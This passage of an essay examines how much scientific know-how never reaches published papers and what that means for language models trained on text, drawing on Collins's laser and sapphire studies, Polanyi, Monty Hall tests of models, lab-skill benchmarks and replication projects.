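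Thurston also described knowledge missing from the papers, which would matter more to a language model than slow reading. Specialists relied on results that might have no written source, and they knew that certain published theorems were false or had incomplete proofs. As a student, he learned these things by asking people. A language model trained on the journals would treat such a theorem as established, and the only sign of a problem might be that later authors avoided using it.

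Such knowledge can also disappear. Early in his career, Thurston proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but his papers assumed a lot of background. Within a few years most people had left the subject, partly, he thought, because newcomers found the papers so hard. By 1994 few mathematicians understood the theory as its specialists had known it. For his next subject, he tried to write down how he really thought and mailed the notes to about 1,200 people. Readers found them inspiring but reported spending three weeks of a seminar working out the details of a single section. They succeeded using the text, but it took far more effort than a conversation would have.

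Thurston was describing his own experience in geometry, and he believed that papers in more algebraic fields contain more of what specialists know. He also had a reason to defend informal communication. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recalls that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work when attacking speculative mathematics, and that he never fully published the proof in question. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should not generalise from what worked for him. In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor (2020) criticise scholars who quote him as evidence about mathematicians in general, since equally distinguished colleagues describe their work very differently.

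### A fringe paper on gravitational waves

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent 45 years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a 2014 study, he sent a small group of them a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard detectors could not work. One physicist called the paper professionally done, but they all decided not to follow it up.

Collins and Thorne (2026) list the reasons in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and had not seen similar papers by him. He had few scientific achievements, and the journal's authors mostly cited each other. The physicists also reacted to the style and to what looked like one more attack on relativity, a cause they thought had been lost long ago. Collins added that their training had taught them which journals and assumptions to take seriously.

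Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn which new ideas to take seriously mainly by talking within small, closed groups of experts. Language models have no access to these conversations, and a new idea has almost no written discussion when it first appears. A model can therefore copy the experts' verdict only after somebody has written it down. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might learn similar criteria from text, because fringe papers are rare in the mainstream literature. But they object that a filter based on how common an idea is would reject every radical innovation. Physicists sometimes make exceptions. Because Joseph Weber had earned their respect, they considered his claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

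### The goat and the car

Collins and Thorne tested models on a variation of the Monty Hall problem, but did not show the fringe paper to any model. In the original problem, one of three boxes contains a car and the other two goats. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to box B, which has a two-thirds chance of containing the car.

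In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suspect that the models had picked up online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. They therefore invented a variant that nobody had discussed, in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse.

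In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne put their version of the Monty Hall problem to 20 language models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. All 20 recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-thirds chance of containing one. Collins and Thorne then explained the original problem to a group of people and asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all mentioned that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

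Discarding replies makes the difference look larger than it was, but even 10 out of 14 against none out of 20 is unlikely to be chance. However, the 20 models were not independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four of Gemini. The people may also have looked for a twist because somebody had just explained the ordinary puzzle to them.

The experiment is weak evidence about speech, because people can learn that goats give milk without joining a closed group of experts. Collins and Thorne acknowledge that their result could also be a case of "overshadowing", in which the huge amount of text about a familiar problem, here Monty Hall, leads a model to ignore what is different about a new one.

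The tested models are also old. The paper appeared in *Synthese* in April 2026, a year after the tests, and by October 2026 the results were 17 months old. Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two as discussion of it spreads, so a newer model's success would not show that its reasoning had improved. A better test would use unpublished puzzles. To test the claim about science, researchers could give models unpublished manuscripts, including some from the fringe, and compare the models' verdicts with specialists' verdicts.

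### Traces of judgement in public text

Most of the physicists' reasons for ignoring the fringe paper have some counterpart in public text. A program can check how often mainstream papers cite a journal, what an author has achieved and whether a group mostly cites itself. The paper's style is visible in its text, and critics of relativity have left a long written record. Experts also judge such work in reviews, online forums and recorded talks. The objection about innovation partly applies to the physicists too, since one admitted that ignoring such papers risks missing "an unknown Einstein".

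A lack of citations is harder to interpret. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers are fringe work and nobody ever cites 19 of them. If 40 per cent of the other 980 papers also go uncited, that adds 392, so an uncited paper has less than a 5 per cent chance of being fringe work. A model would need to combine the lack of citations with other signs. These traces also take time to accumulate, so they are least helpful early on, when specialists already know a result but have not yet written about it.

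### Private messages and recorded talk

Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation. By their definition, part of the "spoken" exchange that models lack already exists as text on the servers of universities and companies. Email and group chat have replaced many telephone calls and corridor visits, and they record who said what and when, but these records are not public.

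Researchers have good reasons to keep their emails private. In 2009 hackers released more than a thousand emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. The emails contained frank opinions of other people's papers, which are useful for learning how experts judge research. Opponents used selected phrases to accuse the scientists of fraud, but several inquiries found none.

Developers of the leading models do not publish how much private messaging or recorded speech they train on. The Pile, an older, open collection that Leo Gao and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, gives some idea. It contained about 825 gibibytes of text. About 10 gibibytes, or little more than 1 per cent, came from YouTube subtitles, chat logs from a software support channel and emails. The emails came mainly from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose messages a regulator had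 made public.

Recorded speech has probably become more common in training data since then. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. At 9,000 words an hour, the rate in Saner and Schunn's recordings, that would be about nine billion words. Some of the videos may have been scientific talks, but a public talk is closer to a paper than to the exchanges Thurston described.

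Private records could be valuable if developers obtained them. Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that people who immerse themselves deeply enough in a group's talk can pass for members without doing its practical work. He and Thorne think models might one day learn in a similar way, but only if their exposure is structured, because physicists learn general physics before joining a specialty. They also warn that unrestricted speech would expose models to claims that closed expert groups normally filter out.

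### Seminars about what papers omit

Asking the people involved can recover some of what was only spoken. *What physics papers don't tell you* (2026), a proposal in *Nature Physics*, recommends an "inverse seminar". According to Labcompare's *New Idea Helps Recover the 'In Between' of Scientific Papers*, Jeremy Levy and Chandralekha Singh of the University of Pittsburgh developed the format, in which a junior scientist presents a paper to the senior scientist who wrote it, without telling them in advance which paper. The author cannot rely on a rehearsed talk and tends to respond with details the presenter could not have known.

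One session covered a 2010 study by Michael Crommie's group on how graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, behaves under strain. Crommie said the discovery was an accident. His group had been studying graphene for other reasons and spent months confused by what they saw, until the theorist Antonio Castro Neto happened to be in his office and recognised it. The paper lists Castro Neto as a co-author but doesn't explain how he became one.

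Levy's team held seven sessions over 27 months, in several fields. Each recording on their website has a permanent identifier so that other researchers can cite it, and a transcript could become training text. But the accounts still rely on memory. The scientists Dunbar studied forgot key steps within days, and Crommie was describing events from more than a decade earlier. A chance visit from a theorist is easier to remember than the failed explanations Crommie's group had discussed in the months before.

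## Laboratory skill that is hard to put into words

An inverse seminar can recover only what the author can put into words, and Marta could not describe how she moved her wrist when she thawed her tubes. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, called this kind of knowledge "tacit knowledge" and believed that all science depends on it.

### Polanyi's argument

Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is cycling. People who can ride a bicycle usually have no idea how they keep their balance, or have a wrong idea, and ride perfectly well anyway. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule for staying upright. A rider who tips to one side by a small angle a must steer into a curve on that side, and the radius r of the curve depends on the speed v:

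r ∝ v²/a

With gravity included, a rider who tips by 6 degrees at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 24 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is about 97 metres. The rule is correct, but it doesn't help a learner, who can't do the calculation quickly enough to stay upright.

Polanyi explained why skills are hard to put into words by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person feeling their way in the dark with a stick attends to the obstacles at its tip and relies on the pressure against their palm without attending to it. Skills consist largely of things people rely on in this way. Describing these things requires attending to them directly, which disrupts the skill. For example, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play.

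Recognition works similarly, and it is closer to laboratory work. Most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that doctors and taxonomists have the same ability. A student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but has to see patients to learn to recognise them, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects.

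Polanyi also answered two objections. The first is that researchers can film a skilled movement and identify its parts. He replied that people had the skill before anyone analysed it, and that practising the parts separately does not teach a learner to combine them. The second is that teachers do pass on skills. He agreed, but he thought pupils have to discover for themselves whatever the teacher could not say.

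These arguments show that people can have a skill without being able to describe it, but not that a learner needs a human teacher. Polanyi cited an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. The participants began to anticipate the shocks but could not identify the syllables that preceded them. They had learned from examples, without a stated rule. Text predictors also learn from examples, and they have picked up a great deal of grammar that no linguist has fully written down. But the examples have to contain the relevant cues, and no written protocol records Marta's wrist movement.

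### The TEA laser

Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories where people were building a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. Most of the parts were ordinary laboratory equipment, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. It was also obvious whether the laser worked, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

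In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports on seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to build one in the summer of 1971. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. There were many papers on the subject, and some of the builders also had preprints and internal reports.

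The successful laboratories had learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Every laboratory that passed on the technique had already built a working laser. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and failed both times. A language model trained on papers would be a similar source. However, two failures are weak evidence, since many attempts also failed at first after visits to laboratories with a working laser.

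Some of the difficulty came from secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves its authors built the device but never contains enough for anyone else to build one. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Even scientists who wanted to help did not always know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Yet a third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and a fourth built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

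The best example is the wire between the laser's large capacitor and its top electrode. It had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which slows changes in the current. According to Physics Today's interview, people who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected but not how far apart they are, so those who had only a diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the connection was too long.

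The study therefore shows that the papers of the early 1970s were not enough, but it does not rule out that another text could have been. Collins mentions one later article with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to follow it when he wrote, but its members had begun by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. He did not know whether they would succeed.

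### Twenty years of sapphire

The other famous case concerns sapphire, which physicists were considering for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. They wanted a material that rings for a long time when struck, because its vibrations interfere less with the signal. The quality factor, Q, measures this:

Q = π f τ

Here f is the frequency of the vibration, and τ is the time the vibration takes to fall to 37 per cent of its initial size. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Until 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. At 40,000 vibrations per second, roughly the frequency of the samples, τ is 53 minutes for a value of 400 million and just under 7 minutes for 50 million.

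Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results, and others suspected that the Russians had special crystals. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group at Glasgow University settled the question. In the summer of 1998, members of the group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, called Checkhov in the paper, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value of Q.

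Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks and never measured a quality factor above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They believed him because they had seen how carefully he worked. In June 1999 he returned with another piece, and after a week of long days they measured more than 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any of the Russian scientists present.

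The difficulty was to hang the crystal from a thread without losing energy through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine silk. He kept the thread very short so that it was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. He also spent half as long pumping out air before each trial run and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. Above all, he was patient and would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a value, whereas the Glasgow physicists had tended to accept one that came up repeatedly in a single morning.

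The thread also needed a little grease. With too little, it stuck and slipped against the crystal, and with too much, the crystal wobbled. Checkhov sometimes used lard, and sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied the ear method and found that it worked only with some people's skin, so they began recording in their notebook whose grease was on the thread.

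*A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial on tacit knowledge, presents this grease as the solution to the mystery, which makes the written sources look less informative than they were. Collins quotes a book by the Moscow group, available in English since 1985, which says that a film of fat is important and suggests pork fat. The book also has a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, though readers could easily have taken it for a rough sketch. But they could not learn from the book how much care each detail needed. An Australian group mentioned in July 1999 that it had reproduced the Russian results independently, with tungsten wire, so learning from the Russians in person may not have been essential.

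### How hard a result was to get

Collins proposed a small change to scientific papers. Authors would report how long it took to get a result for the first time and how hard it still was to repeat. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and the researchers now need about seven runs for a new sample.

These numbers would change how readers interpret their own failures. Suppose a reader tries an experiment 20 times without success, as the Glasgow group did with 20 suspensions. If the reader expects one run in seven to work, the chance of 20 failures in a row is only 5 per cent, and the published result looks doubtful. That chance rises to 89 per cent if the reader knows that beginners succeed about once in 165 runs, so it makes sense to carry on. The calculation ignores the fact that people improve with practice, but the difference is large.

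A model trained on such papers would also have some basis for estimating how long an experiment will take and when to give up. Most papers omit this information, although any laboratory with a dated notebook could supply it in two sentences. Collins thought authors leave it out because admitting difficulty looks like weakness.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. He admitted in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, that all his earlier writing had mixed up the three kinds.

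Relational tacit knowledge is unstated "for no deep reason", such as when someone is keeping it secret or doesn't realise that other people need to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body. Scientists could in principle describe it, even if the description would not help anyone ride. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes with it. A passage from the book, quoted in the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), gives the example of riding a bicycle in traffic, which requires understanding how other road users behave as well as balance. Collins could not foresee any way to make collective tacit knowledge explicit.

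He stressed that most activities involve all three, so the table below sorts examples by the kind that causes the main difficulty.

| Example | Main kind | What writing could convey |
|---|---|---|
| Short connection in the laser | Relational | All of it, in one sentence |
| Rough electrodes that still work | Relational | All of it, once someone has tried them |
| Short thread and shorter pumping for sapphire | Relational | All of it, in a few sentences |
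| Right amount of grease | Relational and somatic | The signs of too much or too little |
| Marta's way of thawing tubes | Somatic | A description, but the learner still has to practise |
| Deciding which fringe papers to ignore | Collective | Some of the reasons |

Much of what delayed the laser builders was relational, as Collins says, and the same seems true of sapphire. A few sentences in this section contain instructions that would have saved several laboratories months of work. The papers omitted them because scientists were competing, space was limited, or nobody had yet noticed that the detail mattered. Replication projects have since encountered similar omissions, and all three kinds also occur in software.

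A text predictor can learn relational knowledge once somebody writes it down in a paper, a thesis or an interview. Somatic knowledge matters less for a model that gives advice than for one that controls a robot, and a robot may need different skills than a person does. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton quotes Collins's remark that a robot with fast enough reactions might be able to ride a bicycle using Polanyi's formula.

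Language models can learn some collective knowledge from text, even though the collective kind looks like the most serious obstacle. In 2001, Collins used speaking a native language as his example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write fluently from text. The same may not be true of knowledge that small groups of specialists share mostly in conversation.

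### Critics of tacit knowledge

Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, questioned in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) whether groups share tacit knowledge at all. Observers tend to assume that people who behave alike have the same hidden knowledge. Turner objected that nobody has explained how identical knowledge could pass from one person to another if neither can state it. He thought it more likely that people form their own habits through practice and correction, and that these habits may differ as long as the results are similar.

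The events in Glasgow fit both accounts. Checkhov may have passed something on, or the Glasgow physicists may have developed their own habits while he corrected them. If Turner is right, an outsider could become equally skilled by another route, as long as something corrects the outsider's mistakes. For a language model, that correction would have to come from experiments or realistic simulations of them, because pretraining corrects only its predictions of text.

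Thornton has a different objection. Scientists who copied a working laser also copied its short connection, without knowing that the length mattered. He argues that this was not tacit knowledge, because nobody knew it, but a feature of the object they copied. This is a fair point about the word "knowledge", but the detail was still missing from the papers. Interviewing the builders would not have revealed it either, though a photograph of the laser might have.

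Other critics accept that tacit knowledge exists but expect it to shrink as techniques mature. Collins agrees in part. Scientists learn which details matter, and manufacturers build difficult steps into equipment that anyone can operate. By 1974, two Canadian companies were making TEA lasers. According to Nature, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argue that tacit knowledge in the life sciences is becoming explicit as communication technology makes it easier to share. Nature also mentions the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, which requires scientists to film their methods.

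Even mature techniques vary, however. In 1992 Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch described how biologists still carried out a routine method for extracting DNA from bacteria in different ways. A skill may also go undescribed when a machine replaces it, since the manual for a ready-made laser doesn't need to explain how to place the capacitor. And because new experiments keep creating new skills, researchers working on a new technique will have the same problem as the laser builders, even if the record of an old one eventually becomes complete.

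### Written questions and work at the bench

Experts have written benchmarks to test whether language models can solve practical laboratory problems. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong and asks for the likely cause or the best next step. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues collected 322 questions from virologists, including questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Experts with internet access correctly answered about 22 per cent of questions in their own areas, compared with about 44 per cent for o3, then OpenAI's leading model.

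This suggests that much practical knowledge is already written down, or that a model can infer it from what is. But the experts had to put each problem into words to ask about it, so the benchmark mostly tests relational knowledge that somebody has managed to state. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can help a person carry out the work.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks, either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet but no language models. The main measure was how many completed the core sequence of tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent did so, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

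After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models may have helped somewhat, but the data are also compatible with a slight disadvantage or with more than twice the chance of success.

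The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on completion. Only four people in one group and five in the other completed the work. If language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The trial also had no group with an experienced teacher, so it cannot show how much a visit from someone like Checkhov would have helped. Its results apply to novices and to models more than a year old. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026.

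Models can score well on benchmarks yet help novices only a little at the bench. Whoever wrote a benchmark question has already noticed that something is wrong and selected the details that matter, whereas a novice has to do both. Someone whose laser did not work because the connection was too long would probably have described the circuit and the gas, but would have had no reason to mention where the capacitor stood. A good adviser might have asked about its position or noticed it in a photograph. Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice, and on the virology benchmark even the best model was wrong more than half the time.

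Long procedures reduce the effect further. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a novice has a 75 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is about 6 per cent. If a model's advice raises the chance to 95 per cent on two steps where the novice lacked information, but does not help with the other eight because they depend on manual skill, the chance of completing the procedure rises only to 9 per cent. A trial with 153 people would probably find no significant difference, even though the advice was very good on those two steps.

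## Replications that needed help from the original researchers

Experienced scientists also get stuck on details that papers leave out. When a competent laboratory tries to replicate an experiment by repeating it and collecting new data, every question it has to ask the original researchers points to something missing from their paper. Replication projects that count these questions give a rough measure of how incomplete papers are.

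### The cancer biology project

From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tracked how often replicators needed information missing from the original papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Referees had to approve a detailed protocol for each paper before laboratory work began, and the team could not write a complete enough protocol for any of the 193 experiments from the paper alone.

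The team rated the clarifications needed as few for 17 experiments, some for 77, moderate for 60, strong for 29 and extreme for 10. In a mild case, the paper omitted catalogue numbers, the cell density at one step and some instrument settings. In an extreme case, the paper also omitted how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse and the exact days on which they took measurements.

The figure of zero out of 193 makes the papers look worse than they were. A formal replication has to follow the original closely, while a biologist who only wants to use a technique can fill small gaps with her own laboratory's standard methods. The replication team sometimes did the same, for instance when a paper didn't explain how to produce prostate tumours in mice. But about half the experiments had gaps that the team rated as moderate or worse.

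The team wrote to the original authors for the missing information. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments. For 32 per cent they gave no help, either because they never replied or because they saw no value in replications. Some replies didn't help much, such as "a standard procedure was used". Authors who received longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful, so the amount of work doesn't explain most of the refusals.

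One team that had published a paper on breast tumours gave the replicators the exact strain of mice, the animals' age, the position and timing of the injections, the microscope settings, and the rule for euthanising sick animals, which had determined how long the experiment lasted. The team had also done a further test that was missing from the paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

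Even a complete, approved protocol often failed in the laboratory. Of the 76 experiments the team started, 51 needed changes to the protocol, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. It completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. It fell short partly because information was missing, but also because costs rose and some materials never arrived. In one case the team waited more than a year for a legal agreement to transfer a piece of DNA, then made its own copy. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* reports that work on four papers began and then stopped without producing any result.

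Researchers have found similar omissions by checking methods sections, without repeating any experiments. In 2013 Nicole Vasilevsky and colleagues checked more than 200 biomedical papers and found that readers could not identify 54 per cent of the materials, such as antibodies and cell lines, precisely enough to obtain the same ones. That year Tammy Hoffmann and colleagues examined reports of clinical trials of 137 treatments that did not involve drugs, such as exercise programmes. The reports adequately described 39 per cent of the treatments, and answers from the authors raised this to 59 per cent. Some authors had not realised that the missing information was important.

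### A year lost to stirring

Asking the authors only works if they know what they left out. *Sorting Out the FACS* (2014), by William Hines and colleagues, describes a case in which nobody knew, and Good Science Project's *Hot Dogs, Cancer Cells, Replication, and AI* (2024) retells it.

Two laboratories, one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and the other at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, were using fluorescence-activated cell sorting (FACS) on breast cells. In this technique, researchers attach fluorescent antibodies to markers on the surface of cells, and a machine sorts the cells one at a time by how they glow. Each laboratory got consistent results, but the two laboratories' results did not match.

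The laboratories compared their instruments, tissue sources, growth media and staining methods, and made sure they were using identical enzymes and antibodies. After a year they still had no explanation, so they met to work side by side and watch each other perform every step.

Two laboratories that got different results when sorting cells traced the difference to how they prepared the tissue. Both stirred solid tissue with an enzyme called collagenase to break it into single cells before sorting. One laboratory stirred at 300 to 500 revolutions per minute for six to eight hours, and the other at 80 revolutions per minute for 18 to 24 hours. Neither had mentioned the speed because it seemed too routine to matter.

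Other work suggests that this step could change the results. *Of Mice and Women*, a review of research on breast stem cells, warns that enzymes may cut off the markers the machine detects, making cells appear to be a different type. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* compares ways of breaking up mouse tissue. Slow overnight digestion gave consistent results, while fast methods from published studies released very few of one of the two main cell types. The paper concludes that the fast methods are hard to use without every detail from their developers, but not that they are faulty.

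Good Science Project argues that "tacit knowledge" is the wrong name for this problem, because anyone can write down a stirring speed, and the hard part was discovering that it mattered. In Collins's scheme, the stirring speed would count as relational knowledge.

The essay then argues that language models trained on papers will be of limited use to science, since nobody will ask the researchers behind millions of papers what they actually did. This is true of details that were never written down. But if both laboratories had recorded their stirring speeds, a program comparing the two records could have listed the difference within minutes. It would probably have listed many harmless differences too, and the laboratories would still have had to test them.

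### Three worm laboratories

In research on ageing, too, one laboratory often finds a result that another can't reproduce, according to Patrick Phillips of the University of Oregon. With Gordon Lithgow at the Buck Institute in California and Monica Driscoll at Rutgers University in New Jersey, he set up a programme in which all three laboratories would run the same experiments to test whether chemicals lengthen the lives of small nematode worms.

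The laboratories first had to make their procedures match, which exposed differences that none of them had thought to report. For example, one laboratory counted a worm's age from the day it hatched, while others counted from the day the egg was laid. A paper that gives a lifespan in days would not normally specify the starting point. The laboratories agreed on common rules and documented everything they did.

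Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips reported the results in 2017. They had studied 22 strains from three species and tested ten chemicals, six of which lengthened life in at least one strain. Results from the three sites agreed well. In a Buck Institute press release, Driscoll credited the detailed documentation and asked journals to remove their limits on the length of methods sections.

The common protocol had removed much of the difference between laboratories, but results still varied more between individual trials than between sites. Some of this variation may be chance, and some may come from conditions that nobody has identified. Even a complete record of what the researchers noticed would not explain the variation caused by those conditions.

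### Better protocols, same results

Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that the median effect size for positive findings was 85 per cent smaller in the completed cancer replications than in the original experiments. Missing details could cause such a drop, but so could false or exaggerated original findings.

Psychologists have tested the two explanations against each other. An earlier project had repeated 100 psychology studies, and in 11 cases the original authors objected to the design of the replication before it began. Only one of the 11 replications succeeded, and critics of the project blamed the designs. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) revised the protocols for ten of these studies to meet the objections and had experts review them, including the original authors where they were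 willing. They then ran the old and revised protocols in parallel, with 13,955 participants at 59 sites.

Some revisions brought the replication closer to the original. For example, a replication of a study on how quickly children notice snakes changed its comparison pictures from caterpillars to frogs. Other revisions adapted the study to new participants, for instance by replacing a story about an employee on honeymoon with one that students would find more familiar.

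If the faulty designs had caused the failures, the revised protocols should have produced much larger effects than the old ones. The table gives effect sizes as correlations (r), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Ten studies | Median number of participants | Median effect (r) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 76 | 0.37 | 10 |
| First replications | 85.5 | 0.11 | 1 |
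| New replications, old protocol | 562.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| New replications, revised protocol | 629.5 | 0.05 | 2 |

On average, the revisions raised the effect by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis. The new story for students may have made a real difference, since the effect was 0.09 with it and 0.02 without it. But 0.09 is still only a third of the original 0.27, and one such difference among ten comparisons could easily arise by chance.

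Ebersole and colleagues also invited other researchers to bet on the outcomes. The 31 who traded expected about three in ten replications to succeed with either protocol, so they didn't expect the revisions to help much. Their bets did not predict which replications would succeed, but only two did, which is too few to test the bets well.

Missing details that an expert could supply do not explain the failures to replicate these ten findings. This result may not apply to cancer biology, because experiments on living cells depend much more on materials and handling than psychology experiments do. A psychology experiment consists largely of instructions, pictures and questions that another laboratory can copy exactly.

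### Telling a missing detail from a false finding

No replication repeats everything about the original study. Nosek and Errington point out in *Making sense of replications* (2017) that it is hard to define what repeating a method means. Someone has to decide which differences are irrelevant, and if the replication fails, anyone can blame one of those differences.

The best evidence that a missing detail matters is that changing it changes the result. The stirring speed is a convincing explanation because it is specific and any laboratory can try both speeds. *Many Labs 5* applied the same test to the faults that critics had named, and correcting most of them made no measurable difference.

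It also helps to check whether the earlier steps of the experiment worked. In one cancer replication, the team planned to inject mice with tumour cells that glow and give them a drug once the glow reached a set level. The mice became ill, but the team detected no glow, so it could not test the drug. The team then selected brighter cells, worked out new timings in a pilot study and completed the experiment. In another replication, at least 80 per cent of the cells had to carry an added gene before the main experiment could start. The team gave up after failing to reach that level, even with new cells and advice from the original authors. Errington and colleagues stress that such a failure leaves the original claim untested. The failure may still raise doubts about the claim if the original method seems unable to produce the reported result.

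Objections are more credible when critics make them before they know the outcome. One team replicating a cancer study tested a drug on cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, but could not obtain all of the original cell lines. The referees accepted substitutes when they reviewed the plan. After the team found no significant effect, referees argued that the substitutes might be the reason and wanted the team to call the result inconclusive. The team mentioned the possibility in its paper but refused to call the result inconclusive because nobody had tested that explanation.

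If an effect depends on an unreported detail that laboratories handle differently, it should be strong in some laboratories and absent in others. In *Many Labs 5*, only one of the ten findings varied noticeably between sites. Of 111 effect sizes from the new and earlier replications, only four were as large as the original. These results fit effects that are small or absent everywhere better than effects that depend on a detail most laboratories missed.

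Appeals to unstated skill are harder to deal with. Suppose a finding has an even chance of being true, and attempts to replicate a false finding fail 95 per cent of the time. If attempts to replicate a true one fail only 20 per cent of the time, a single failure lowers the chance that the finding is true to 17 per cent. If the paper omits a detail, so that strangers fail 60 per cent of the time even when the finding is true, the chance falls only to 39 per cent. But if we accept the original researcher's claim that outsiders lack the necessary skill and would fail 95 per cent of the time whether or not the finding is true, the chance stays at 50 per cent no matter how many laboratories fail, and failed replications give us no reason to abandon a false finding.

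The defence is sometimes correct, as it largely was for the Russian measurements of sapphire. Checkhov's success in Glasgow made those measurements credible, but a stricter test would also keep the skilled person from knowing which result to expect.

Marta could take such a test if her successor failed to replicate her finding that heat protects yeast. A colleague would freeze heated and unheated yeast in tubes marked only with code numbers, and Marta would thaw them all. If more of the heated cells survived, her finding would hold, and her successor's problem would be how he thaws the yeast. If the difference disappeared, she had probably been treating the heated tubes more gently without noticing.

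### Protocols as training text

Replication projects publish some of this missing information. The cancer project published approved protocols for 87 experiments from 29 papers, with the referees' comments, and put data and other materials online. A developer could pair each original paper with the much longer protocol needed to repeat its experiments. The reports on completed replications also describe what went wrong and how the team changed the procedure.

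A model trained on such pairs would learn more about what to ask than about the answers. It might learn that papers tend to omit cell density and the timing of injections, and ask about them when planning an experiment. It could not work out the density a particular laboratory used if nothing in the paper indicates it. There are also very few of these pairs, and they take a long time to make. The team took an average of 197 weeks to replicate a cancer paper, from choosing the paper to having the results accepted for publication.

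## Rebuilding machine-learning papers from their text and code

Machine learning should be the easiest field to rebuild from its written record. Its researchers write programs that learn from data, and an experiment consists of running one of these programs. Almost nothing depends on manual skill, and repeating an experiment takes computer time rather than new mice or tissue.

A program also records details that its author never thought about. If the stirring that delayed two laboratories by a year had been a step in a program, its speed would have had to appear in the program or in code it calls, because the step could not have run without it.

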